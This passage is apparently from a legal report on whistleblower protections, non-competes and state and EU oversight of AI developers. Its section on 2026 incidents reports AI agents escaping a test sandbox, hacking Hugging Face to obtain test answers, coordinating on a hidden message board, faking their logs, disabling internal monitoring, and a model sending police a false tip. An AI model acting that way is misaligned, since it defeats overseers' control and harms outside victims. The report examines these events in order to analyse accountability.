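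At least one court, Delaware's Court of Chancery, has relied on the exception. It did so in *NuVasive v. Miles*, an unpublished opinion about enforcing a non-compete despite California's policy, according to JD Supra. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware companies often choose that state's law in their share agreements, so an AI company could try the same approach with its most senior staff. No AI company is publicly known to have done so.

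It might fail in a California court, because the exception only removes the protection of Section 925 and doesn't validate the non-compete itself. Section 16600.5 came seven years later and makes no exception for people with lawyers. A judge could reasonably decide that the newer and more specific law prevails, or that the legislature deliberately left the 2017 exception in place. Until this is settled, the researchers companies most want to keep have slightly less certain protection than their assistants. California's other employment laws encourage workers to consult a lawyer before signing, so a careful researcher could weaken her position by following that advice.

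### The presumption against reach outside the state

Section 16600.5 is unusual in mentioning other states. Most California statutes do not, so courts presume that they apply only to conduct inside the state. For employees who cross state lines, it is hard to decide which facts place a job inside California.

The modern cases began with three instructors who taught customers to use Oracle's software. They lived in Colorado and Arizona but sometimes worked in California, and they wanted overtime pay under its rules. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), the California Supreme Court held that those rules covered the full days and weeks they had worked in the state. It also held that the presumption that state law does not apply outside California holds "in full force" for the Unfair Competition Law (quoted in Gibson Dunn 2011), so the instructors could not use that law to claim overtime for work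 done elsewhere.

*Ward v. United Airlines* (2020) concerned pilots and flight attendants who wanted pay statements in the form that California requires. The court told judges to ask what connection with California each statute's text and purpose call for, rather than apply one general rule. The pay-statement rule covers people who do most of their work in California, and those who work mostly in no single state but are based there, regardless of where they live or pay taxes. In *Oman v. Delta Air Lines*, decided the same day, the court held that the rule generally does not cover people who work in California only occasionally, for less than a day at a time. One of the *Oman* plaintiffs was based at a New York airport, according to Advocate's *Golden State boundaries*.

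The principle applied to flight attendants also matters to any company with staff in several places, including AI developers. A London researcher who spends a few days at the San Francisco office each quarter probably gains little under California law. If she worked there for a whole month, she might have a claim to overtime for that month, unless her pay exempted her, without gaining any other Californian right.

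The newest ruling concerns remote work. Pejman Saberin worked from Utah for Alation, a software company headquartered in California. Police arrested him in Florida in October 2023, Alation dismissed him, and the criminal case later collapsed. He sued under two California statutes that restrict employers' use of arrest records. According to Mayer Brown's *Does California Employment Law Follow Workers Across State Lines?* (2026), a California court of appeal held in July 2026 that neither statute protected him. One of his agreements chose California law, but the court reasoned that this law includes a presumption against applying California statutes outside the state. Alation's California headquarters did not bring him under the statutes either.

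The case depended on where the company had made its decision. Two executives had dismissed Saberin while both were in Illinois. One of them normally worked from home in California, but the court did not think that mattered because he was away at the time. A human resources employee in California had given some input, but too little to make her a real participant. If other courts follow this approach, a company could avoid some California statutes by holding the dismissal meeting in another state. That seems odd, and a judge who suspected a company of doing this deliberately might look more closely at who had really made the decision.

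### Whistleblowers who work elsewhere

Mayer Brown cautions that whistleblower laws may have a different reach from the arrest-record statutes, and no California appellate court seems to have settled how far Section 1102.5 covers remote staff. The closest ruling is the Ninth Circuit's *Daramola v. Oracle America* (2024). Tayo Daramola, a Canadian citizen living in Montreal, worked remotely for Oracle's Canadian subsidiary. He resigned rather than "take part in fraud" and sued in California under two federal whistleblower laws and Section 1102.5. Oncidi (2024) reports that the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of all three claims.

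According to Mondaq, the court reasoned that Daramola was a Canadian employee of a Canadian employer, under a contract governed by Canadian law, and that his use of Oracle's servers in California did not change that. A London researcher employed by an AI company's British subsidiary is in much the same position, even if she trains models on the parent company's computers every day. But the court's analysis concentrated on the federal laws, and Woodworth notes that it rejected the state claims for the same reasons. State courts need not follow a federal court's reading of state law, so a better-argued case about Section 1102.5 might still succeed.

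The outcome is harder to predict for an employee who worked full time in Texas. She would have no claim if Section 1102.5 worked like the pay-statement rule in *Ward*, but she might have one if it worked like the arrest-record statutes in *Saberin* and managers in San Francisco decided to dismiss her. In discrimination cases, courts already consider whether the employer's conduct took place in California. In *Campbell v. Arco Marine* (1996), a court of appeal asked whether anyone at the company's California headquarters had taken part in or approved the harassment of an out-of-state employee.

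She can also argue from the purpose of a whistleblower law. The state wants to learn about lawbreaking in California, and it loses that information whether a company silences someone in Oakland or in Austin. This argument is stronger for SB 53, which protects reports to California's attorney general about models whose effects extend beyond the state. SB 53's requirement that companies notify remote staff of their rights may also hint at a wider reach, although a remote employee could live in Sacramento. But the legislature did not mention other states in SB 53, although it had done so two years earlier in Section 16600.5. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the Labor Code's whistleblower rules cover only employees whose contracts are under California law. After *Saberin*, even such a contract may not be enough to bring an employee under those rules.

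### Google DeepMind in London

Google DeepMind is based in London but also employs researchers in Mountain View, California, so people doing similar work for the company are under two legal systems. In 2025 former staff told Business Insider that DeepMind used non-competes in Britain, whose length depended on seniority and role. The restriction reportedly lasted about six months for some researchers on Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, and up to a year for some senior staff. They stayed on full pay during this period, which British employers call "garden leave". One former employee described a year as "forever in AI", according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, complained publicly that staff were asking him how to escape the clauses.

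Google told Business Insider that its contracts were in line with market standards and that, because its work was sensitive, it used non-competes selectively to protect its legitimate interests. This wording is quite close to the legal test in English courts, which treat a non-compete as void unless it goes no further than is reasonable to protect a legitimate business interest, such as trade secrets. In *Tillman v Egon Zehnder* (2019), the UK Supreme Court found a six-month non-compete too wide because it also barred the employee from holding shares in a competitor. The court struck out those words and upheld the rest, whereas a California court would have voided the whole restriction. Six months for someone who knows how Google trains Gemini looks defensible under the English test. A year is more doubtful, though English courts have accepted that length for senior people.

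In 2023 the UK's Conservative government said it would limit non-competes to three months, but it lost power in 2024 before legislating. In November 2025 the Labour government published a working paper on further options, including a full ban and a ban for workers below a salary threshold, and took comments until February 2026. The law had not changed by then. A ban with a salary threshold would do little for AI researchers, because almost all of them earn more than any likely threshold. The 2023 plan would also have left paid notice periods alone, so DeepMind could have written a nine-month notice period into its contracts and kept most of the delay before researchers could join a competitor.

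For someone thinking about reporting a danger, the London clauses do less financial harm than an unpaid non-compete. If the hypothetical researcher's employer paid her throughout a year-long non-compete, she would avoid the expected loss of $300,000 in pay. She would still lose touch with a fast-moving field and probably lose her unvested shares. Under *General Billposting v Atkinson* (1909), an English employer also generally cannot enforce a non-compete against someone it dismissed in breach of her contract, for instance without the notice it promised.

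Her report itself may have better protection in London than in San Francisco. British whistleblower law covers "workers", including many contractors and agency staff. It protects them if they reasonably believe that a report is in the public interest and shows that the health or safety of any individual is likely to be in danger. She does not have to identify a broken law or predict more than 50 deaths. A researcher who found that a model was very good at helping human hackers attack hospitals could report it to her employer or a suitable regulator, while a researcher in San Francisco would first have to find a violation of law. But Britain has no dedicated AI regulator to receive the report, and its rules for going to the press are much stricter.

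DeepMind therefore uses non-competes where the law allows them and omits them elsewhere. This is decent evidence that California's ban changes what companies put in contracts, but poor evidence about how researchers behave. Fortune (2026) reports figures from Zeki Data showing that DeepMind now adds about two research and engineering staff for every one who leaves, compared with roughly 12 before. OpenAI's ratio in 2025 was 5.7 and Anthropic's was 22. The clauses did not prevent the fall in DeepMind's ratio, though it might have fallen faster without them. Meta, with a ratio of three, did little better than DeepMind even though most of its researchers were presumably in places where non-competes are harder to use.

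These figures don't separate London from Mountain View. Nobody outside DeepMind knows how many people have the clauses. The company also tightened its rules on publishing research during the same period, which Zeki thinks may have weakened its appeal. A useful test would compare how quickly people at the same grade moved from each office to competitors, but nobody has published one.

The comparison also doesn't show that non-competes keep people quiet. In April 2025, the same month the clauses were first reported, the Financial Times wrote that about 300 of DeepMind's London staff were seeking to join a union, partly over the sale of its technology to military customers. They were willing to complain together while they had less freedom to leave, perhaps because leaving was hard, as Hirschman's theory allows, or because British law protects union members fairly well.

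### Four people at the same company

Suppose a large frontier developer headquartered in San Francisco has four people testing its models for dangerous abilities. One is an employee in San Francisco, another works in London for the company's British subsidiary, a third is a direct employee who works from home in Texas, and the fourth is a freelancer in San Francisco hired by the project. The table shows which California laws protect each of them.

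| | SB 53 | Section 1102.5 | Ban on non-competes |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco researcher | Yes | Yes | Yes; unsettled if her own lawyer negotiated a clause choosing another state's law |
| London researcher | Probably not; untested | Probably not, after *Daramola* | Not in an English court; unsettled in California |
| Remote employee in Texas | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled; probably not in a Texas court |
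| San Francisco contractor | Only if a court treats her as an employee | Only if a court treats her as an employee | Probably |

The contractor may count as an employee despite her title. California's Labor Code presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves, among other things, that her work lies outside its usual business, and testing AI models is plainly part of an AI company's business. Some professionals and independent firms are exempt from that test, and a company would surely claim an exemption, but a freelancer it hired directly could make a serious argument that she is an employee. A tester employed by an outside firm would find that much harder to argue. The California Code's non-compete ban covers "anyone" whom a contract restrains, so the contractor doesn't need to be an employee to rely on it. However, the California Supreme Court applies a more flexible test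 to restraints between businesses, and the company might describe her as a business.

If the London researcher moved to San Francisco for a new job before her non-compete ended, an English court could still order her not to start, but she could sue in California under Section 16600.5. Her argument would be better than Hermalyn's in one respect, because the group that employed her has its headquarters in California. The company would reply that her employer was the British subsidiary. Few researchers would want to bring such a case at their own expense when an employer such as DeepMind would pay them to wait.

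The employee in Texas has the least legal protection of the four. Texas courts enforce reasonable non-competes, and the state's whistleblower statute covers only public employees. Private employees have a narrow claim if an employer fires them solely for refusing to commit a crime, as the Texas Supreme Court held in *Sabine Pilot v. Hauck* (1985), but that claim doesn't cover an evaluator fired for reporting a dangerous model. The London researcher can fall back on British law, but unless California's statutes reach Texas, the Texas employee would have to rely on federal laws written mainly for securities fraud, even though she may know as much about the model as her colleague in San Francisco.

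## The 2026 AI agent incidents and the law California used

California's whistleblower rules give the state leverage over AI companies only if employees use them. In July 2026, half a year after SB 53 took effect, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions) escaped from a test at OpenAI and hacked into another company. More incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta came to light over the following months. Nobody has publicly credited a whistleblower with revealing any of them. When the attorney general sued OpenAI in November, he relied on the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, both much older than the AI industry.

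### Who revealed the incidents

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so it had switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in its public products. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that the agents were supposed to have no internet access but exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to obtain the answers to the test.

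Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that the agents were its own. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents in its test only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days after it happened.

OpenAI then let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents had found a hidden message board and 700 had joined the attack. The investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded to the problem.

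The table shows who made each of the main incidents public.

| Incident | Who made it public | When in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 16 and 21 July |
| Anthropic and Meta models break out of tests | Anthropic and Meta | Days after OpenAI |
| The scale of the Hugging Face attack and the agents' coordination | Outside investigators, with OpenAI's permission | Late August |
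| OpenAI agents hijack a German website in May | The press | September |
| OpenAI agents enter an Australian government health database | The press | 23 September |
| OpenAI agents suppress alerts and disable monitoring inside the company | OpenAI | Early October |
| An Anthropic model sends Philadelphia police a false tip | The press, citing officials | 12 October |

Companies often disclosed incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents and promised to lean towards openness when it was unsure how much an incident mattered.

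The table shows no whistleblower, but this is weak evidence that nobody blew the whistle, because reports to the attorney general and to a company's own channel are not public. Some of the press stories may also have come from employees who risked talking to a reporter. The attorney general's first yearly report, due in 2027, may show whether any covered employees went to the state.

### Whether the attack was a critical safety incident

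At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm of a kind that nobody has reported. That leaves the fourth, which covers a model that deceives its developer and has conditions about tests and catastrophic risk.

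When Arnold and Llerena applied this definition in July, they could not tell whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had just used every means available to complete their task. METR later found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes deception much easier to argue, but it published this about two weeks after Snow testified. In September a spokesperson for his office still defended the law's narrow scope, saying that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

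The attack is probably not excluded just because it began during a test. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment, and there is no sign that it meant to provoke deception or an attack on a real company.

The condition about catastrophic risk is the most doubtful. Arnold and Llerena thought the attack fell far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage described in SB 53. But the definition concerns what the event shows about future risk, and hundreds of agents attacking a real company without human direction looks like one of the routes to catastrophe that SB 53 lists. Whether the condition was met depends on facts that outsiders still lack, such as how strong the barriers were, what the instructions encouraged and how hard it was to stop the agents. Arnold and Llerena object that a reporting law should produce this kind of information, whereas SB 53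 requires someone to have it before the duty to report applies.

OpenAI's October disclosure is a better candidate than the attack on Hugging Face. The agents that suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring were in use inside the company, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), so the exception for tests may not matter. It is still debatable whether the agents' behaviour showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI may have reported the behaviour to the state confidentially.

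### Who could have warned the state

Suppose a security engineer at OpenAI noticed in June that agents were escaping the test environment and using other people's computers. She would almost certainly have been a covered employee, and she would not have had to wait for a critical safety incident before reporting. But a few misused servers would hardly have given her reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe on the scale that SB 53 requires. She would have had a stronger case after the July attack, but Hugging Face had already made it public by then.

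She would have had a better chance under Section 1102.5 if she could have pointed to a suspected violation of law. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its internal policies. Any employee could have reported that as a violation if the policies were part of OpenAI's published safety framework, but not if they were only internal documents.

Federal and state laws against computer intrusion might also have helped. They generally punish people who knowingly enter a computer without permission, but no court has settled what a company "knows" when its AI agents do this. An employee would have had more reason to suspect a crime if managers had continued the tests after learning of an escape than if they had noticed nothing.

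The Unfair Competition Law may be the most important of these routes. If OpenAI misled the public about how securely it tested its models, an employee who knew this could have reported a violation of state law. Devin Kim makes a similar argument against xAI, but his lawyers quote no specific promise about Grok. OpenAI's alleged assurances about monitoring and isolated testing are more concrete, so an engineer could more easily show that they were false. A ruling for the state on this point would protect a wider range of warnings by AI employees, even if the whistleblower statutes stayed the same.

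People outside the company had less information to report. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from any member of the public, but a report must explain why the incident qualifies, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. Hugging Face could describe the break-in but could not know whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. A contractor working on the test might have known, but SB 53 would not have protected her.

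### The Attorney General's suit

Attorney General Bonta served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI in September, and on 16 November he sued the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the business, OpenAI Group, in San Francisco Superior Court. Reuters describes the suit as the first by a state over the cyberattacks.

His claim under the Unfair Competition Law has two main parts. He alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, when it had ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping. He also alleges that OpenAI acted unlawfully or unfairly by letting agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. For the first part, the state only has to prove that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead the public, not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone.

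The other claim is for public nuisance, which covers conduct, such as pollution, that interferes with the rights of a community or many people. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet. He has some precedent for extending nuisance law to a dangerous business practice. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California court of appeal held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes although they knew it was dangerous. But the attack on Hugging Face ended after two and a half days, whereas the lead paint was still on the walls, so OpenAI can argue that a fear of future attacks is not a nuisance.

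The state answers that the attacks are continuing. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which could suggest 80 break-ins. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are cases the company reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have harmed nobody. In another case, agents allegedly gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI.

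Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. According to the complaint, the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. A state can ask a court to enforce a subpoena without suing over the underlying conduct, but a lawsuit lets its lawyers demand internal documents and question OpenAI's staff under oath.

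OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general, and would continue to do so. His response does not directly address the charge about the subpoenas. As for the complaint that OpenAI was singled out, TheWrap reports that Bonta said in September his office was also examining Anthropic.

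### What the state could win

Bonta wants a court order requiring OpenAI to install monitoring systems and test its models in secure environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). SB 53 gives the state no comparable power, since it mostly requires companies to write their own safety rules and follow them. If a judge granted the order, California would in effect supervise how OpenAI develops models before release.

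He also seeks restitution, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two defendants would together owe $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum of $1 million for a single violation. But courts can count violations in other ways. In 2022 a California court of appeal upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, after the trial judge counted hundreds of thousands of deceptive communications as violations. If a judge found that OpenAI had misled one million Californian customers and counted each as a violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion for each defendant.

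SB 53 is not among the laws named on the first page of the complaint. The state could base a claim on a breach of SB 53 under the Unfair Competition Law's ban on "unlawful" practices, but press accounts of the suit mention no such claim. Leaving it out would make sense because OpenAI could quote the state's own emergency office, which had said that the attack was not reportable, and the state would have to argue about thresholds that the Unfair Competition Law does not contain.

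The case also does not depend on a known insider. The count of more than 80 incidents came from the company. The state's lawyers quote "current and former employees of OpenAI" who warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", but their warning is a prediction about AI development, not evidence of what happened during the tests.

Unlike the ban on non-competes, the Unfair Competition Law lets officials choose whom to sue and what to demand, though an attorney general could also use that discretion to settle for little.

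### The suit against five developers

Four days earlier, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other organisations had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in the same court. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* makes a single claim and seeks only a court order. The plaintiffs argue that the companies "must be stopped" because none has a realistic plan to prevent its models from causing harm.

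Their evidence is also public. They cite press reports of agents trying to hack a university library in New Mexico and bypassing a paywall around Georgia's vote counts. They also cite statements by the companies and their leaders, including Dario Amodei's estimate of about a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" and Anthropic's warning in its share filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

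These quotations help show that the companies knew of the danger, but they could weaken a deception case, because it is hard to accuse a company of hiding a risk that its chief executive discusses in interviews. Bonta avoids this problem by focusing on assurances about specific safeguards, which could be false even if OpenAI was frank about the risks of AI in general.

Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs must also show that they lost money or property because of an unfair practice, a requirement added to the Unfair Competition Law in 2004. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court allowed an organisation to sue because it had diverted staff time to counter an insurer's policy. Public Citizen and the others will probably have to show something similar. A judge may also be reluctant to decide an industry's future under a general statute, and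 courts sometimes leave complex economic questions to the legislature.

### What ties the suits to California

Bonta can connect his case to California through OpenAI's conduct there, its statements to customers there, and harm to people there. His claim about misleading statements depends mainly on customers, so it would probably still be viable if OpenAI moved its headquarters and researchers to Texas. Reuters reports that he also accuses OpenAI of impeding Californians' use of property by disrupting local organisations. This alleged harm looks like the weakest connection, since the best-known victims were outside California. Hugging Face is based in New York, and other targets were in Australia and Germany.

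The state's complaint about unsafe testing therefore depends heavily on conduct in California. The presumption from *Sullivan v. Oracle* against applying the Unfair Competition Law outside the state could be an obstacle for Bonta. But in *Norwest Mortgage v. Superior Court* (1999), a court of appeal allowed people outside the state to use the law against conduct inside it, which helps him. If OpenAI's staff in San Francisco designed and supervised the tests, the state can argue that the wrong happened there, even if the computers and the victims were elsewhere. If a London team had run them, OpenAI could argue that the state was trying to regulate research in Britain.

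Where researchers work may therefore matter even when the state does not use employment law. It affects whether a court can control testing, which is what the state most wants to change, while where customers are mainly affects the claim about what OpenAI told them. In the Public Citizen suit, this could matter most for SpaceX. The other four developers are based in California, but SpaceX is based in Texas, so the plaintiffs would have to rely on its Californian customers or on xAI staff's work in Palo Alto.

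Bonta has another source of leverage over OpenAI. In 2025 he and Delaware's attorney general claimed the right to review its restructuring because OpenAI was a Delaware nonprofit headquartered in California, according to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?* The business newsletter Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, reports that he then signed a binding agreement that requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. If OpenAI broke the agreement, California might have a simpler case than a nuisance claim, but the state has no such agreement with the other developers.

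### What insider evidence could add

An insider could help the state most by showing what OpenAI's managers knew in May and June. Little independent evidence of this is public, because METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine how the company responded to the warning signs. Knowledge matters for the nuisance claim because the paint companies in *ConAgra* were liable partly because they knew about the danger. It also affects the size of penalties under the Unfair Competition Law, since the judge must consider whether the misconduct was wilful and how long it lasted. If emails showed that an engineer warned that agents had escaped and a manager told the team to carry on, the state could argue that OpenAI took the risk deliberately.

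Insiders could also tell the state what to ask for. A company can answer a broad request with blog posts, but that is harder when the state asks about a particular incident report or a meeting on a particular day. Insiders' help would be most useful for incidents with no outside victim to report them. Hugging Face had the skill to detect an attack and a reason to publicise it, but the public knows almost nothing about most of the 80 or more losses of control.

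But an employee's account could not replace OpenAI's own records. Nobody watched 700 agents at once, so only the logs can show what they did, and the agents falsified some of the logs. An insider also cannot supply a legal basis for the order that Bonta wants. If the judge decides that unsafe testing is neither unfair nor a nuisance, proof that managers knew about it would not change that ruling, although it might persuade legislators to write a new law.

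The suit has made it somewhat safer for OpenAI's current employees to come forward. An employee who answers Bonta's request for information can cite his complaint to show they had reason to believe the company broke the law, which is usually the hardest part of a claim under Section 1102.5.

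## Laws tied to where AI is sold: New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York, Illinois and the European Union all have laws that bind AI companies based elsewhere that sell their models there. California's labor laws may not protect an evaluator in Texas, but a law that applies because of sales doesn't depend on where she lives or whether she reports anything. The New York and Illinois laws also refer to where a company develops and operates its models, so the location of its staff still matters under those two laws.

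### What brings a company within reach

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and in March 2026 she signed an amendment that replaced its text with one close to SB 53. The amending bill from the New York State Assembly (2026) limits the act to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". Offering a chatbot to New Yorkers counts as deploying its model. The act also seems to cover a model before anyone can buy it if a team in a company's Manhattan office helps to train it or uses it for internal work. A model that the company built and used only in San Francisco would stay outside the act until its release.

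Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has no general clause on territory. Most of its duties apply to large frontier developers, without reference to where they are based or where they build their models. Only the section requiring large developers to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee mentions developing, deploying or operating a model in the state. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, a law firm's alert, reads all three state laws as covering any developer whose models people in those states can use. That is probably right for released models, though only New York's text comes close to saying it. For an unreleased model with no link to Illinois, a company could cite *Avery v. State Farm* (2005), in which the Illinois Supreme Court limited the state's consumer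 fraud statute to transactions that occur "primarily and substantially" in Illinois.

Of these laws, the EU's AI Act is the most clearly tied to sales. It applies to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based, and a free product counts if it is supplied commercially. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Companies with such models must assess and reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents.

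The EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. But a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, and it can learn this during training. The Commission's guidelines also treat the duty to manage risk as starting with pretraining. A company that never meant to offer a model in Europe would still have a good argument that none of these requirements applied to it.

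### What officials can compel

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, require the company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of its revenue from the first nine months of 2026 alone would be $990 million, or 990 times SB 53's maximum penalty. The Commission can also fine a company for an incomplete or misleading answer to a request for information. OpenAI allegedly answered California's subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages, and a similar reply to the Commission could lead to a large fine.

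The American penalties are much smaller. New York and Illinois can each fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both states forbid such developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement. The statement mainly lists the company's owners, offices and contacts, though the requirement resembles a licence. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, which Anthropic earns in less than a second, plus any unpaid fee.

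Illinois's audit requirement is a more serious power. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has followed its safety framework. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. Because the framework must cover risks from internal use, auditors should see some evidence about unreleased models. The developer chooses and pays the auditor but cannot make payment depend on the result. It must also publish a redacted report.

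The law firm Akerman compares Illinois's approach to federal securities law, since the state can make a company disclose information but cannot decide which models are good or bad. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. OpenAI endorsed SB 315.

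Employee protections require only that a company treat its staff fairly, but they can bring out information the company did not choose to give, and these laws need that information. New York and Illinois, like California, rely on large developers' own summaries of the risks from internal use. If an employee reported a test that a summary left out, an auditor would know which files to request.

States could also compare the information they receive. New York's new AI office, part of its Department of Financial Services, may pass companies' reports to other governments. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators to do this. California's attorney general could then check an employee's account against what her company had told New York.

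### Whistleblower rules outside California

The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, although Mondaq's alert lists such protections among the obligations in all three states. New York relies on Section 740 of its Labor Law, which covers every industry. Since 2022 it has protected former employees and individual contractors as well as current staff. They may tell a supervisor or a public body about conduct they reasonably believe breaks the law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety".

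An evaluator in Manhattan who found that a model was very good at helping human hackers could therefore report it to a state agency, and so could a freelancer. Neither would have to identify a broken law or predict more than 50 deaths. The evaluator would normally have to try to tell her employer first, unless the danger was imminent or she expected the company to destroy evidence. If her employer dismissed her for the report, she could seek reinstatement, lost pay and sometimes punitive damages. This general statute protects most AI staff better than any California law does.

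Illinois's SB 315 copies the protection for covered employees in California's SB 53 and adds the state's emergency management agency to the permitted recipients of their reports. Both laws require an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes this requirement as going beyond California's. The older Illinois Whistleblower Act matters more because it protects any employee who tells a government agency or a supervisor, in good faith, about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not the danger breaks a law.

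SB 315 also adds a sentence to that act forbidding retaliation against an employee who discloses "in good faith any violation" of the new AI law. The act's general clauses specify who must receive a disclosure, but this sentence does not. Read literally, it would protect someone who told a newspaper that her company had ignored its own safety framework, though a judge might decide that legislators meant the usual recipients. Other parts of the law look hastily written. The clause meant to exempt covered employees' reports from public-records requests cites Section 30, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. The penalties of up to $3 million do not apply to retaliation, so an employee would have to sue under the older act.

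According to Tam in *United States*, Connecticut has taken a narrower approach than the other states, focusing on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection.

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires each member state to protect people who report breaches of EU law that they learned about through work, including contractors, former staff and job applicants. Once a whistleblower shows that she made a report and suffered harm, the employer must prove that it acted for other reasons. The AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the Act, and this protection has applied fully since August 2026. In principle the directive does not cover dangers that break no law. But the AI Act imposes a duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, so leaving a serious danger in a released model unaddressed may itself be a breach.

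| | Who has protection | Dangers that break no law | Reports to the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Yes, on a catastrophic scale | No |
| Section 1102.5, California | Employees | No | No |
| Section 740, New York | Employees, former employees, individual contractors | Yes | No |
| Whistleblower Act, Illinois | Employees | Yes | Possibly, for breaches of the AI law |
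| Whistleblower Directive, EU | Workers, contractors, former staff, applicants | No, but an unaddressed risk may be a breach | After an unanswered report, or in an emergency |

### A San Francisco researcher who reports to Brussels

In November 2025 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, opened an online reporting tool for people who work with AI developers. The tool accepts anonymous reports and lets officials send questions back. An evaluator in San Francisco can use it if she learns that her company has given the Commission a false account of its tests on a model it sells in Europe.

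European law probably does not protect her job. The directive takes effect through member states' national laws, which govern employment in those states. An Irish or French court would be unlikely to hear a claim against an American company for firing a Californian in California, and a California judge would apply California law.

California law does not clearly cover her report either. The Commission is not among SB 53's permitted recipients. Section 1102.5 protects reports to "a government or law enforcement agency" without specifying an American one, but the information must reveal a violation of local, state or federal law. A company that misled European officials might also have misled Californian customers or investors, which could be such a violation. Otherwise, she would have the same problem as Devin Kim, whose allegation that xAI evaded European testing rules does little to help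 his claim.

The company could also accuse her of disclosing trade secrets. Federal whistleblower immunity covers disclosures to federal, state or local officials, but not to European Union officials.

She would be safer if she also sent the facts to California's attorney general and could connect them to a violation of California law. If the company then fired her, it might still argue that it did so because of her report to Brussels, which no American law protected.

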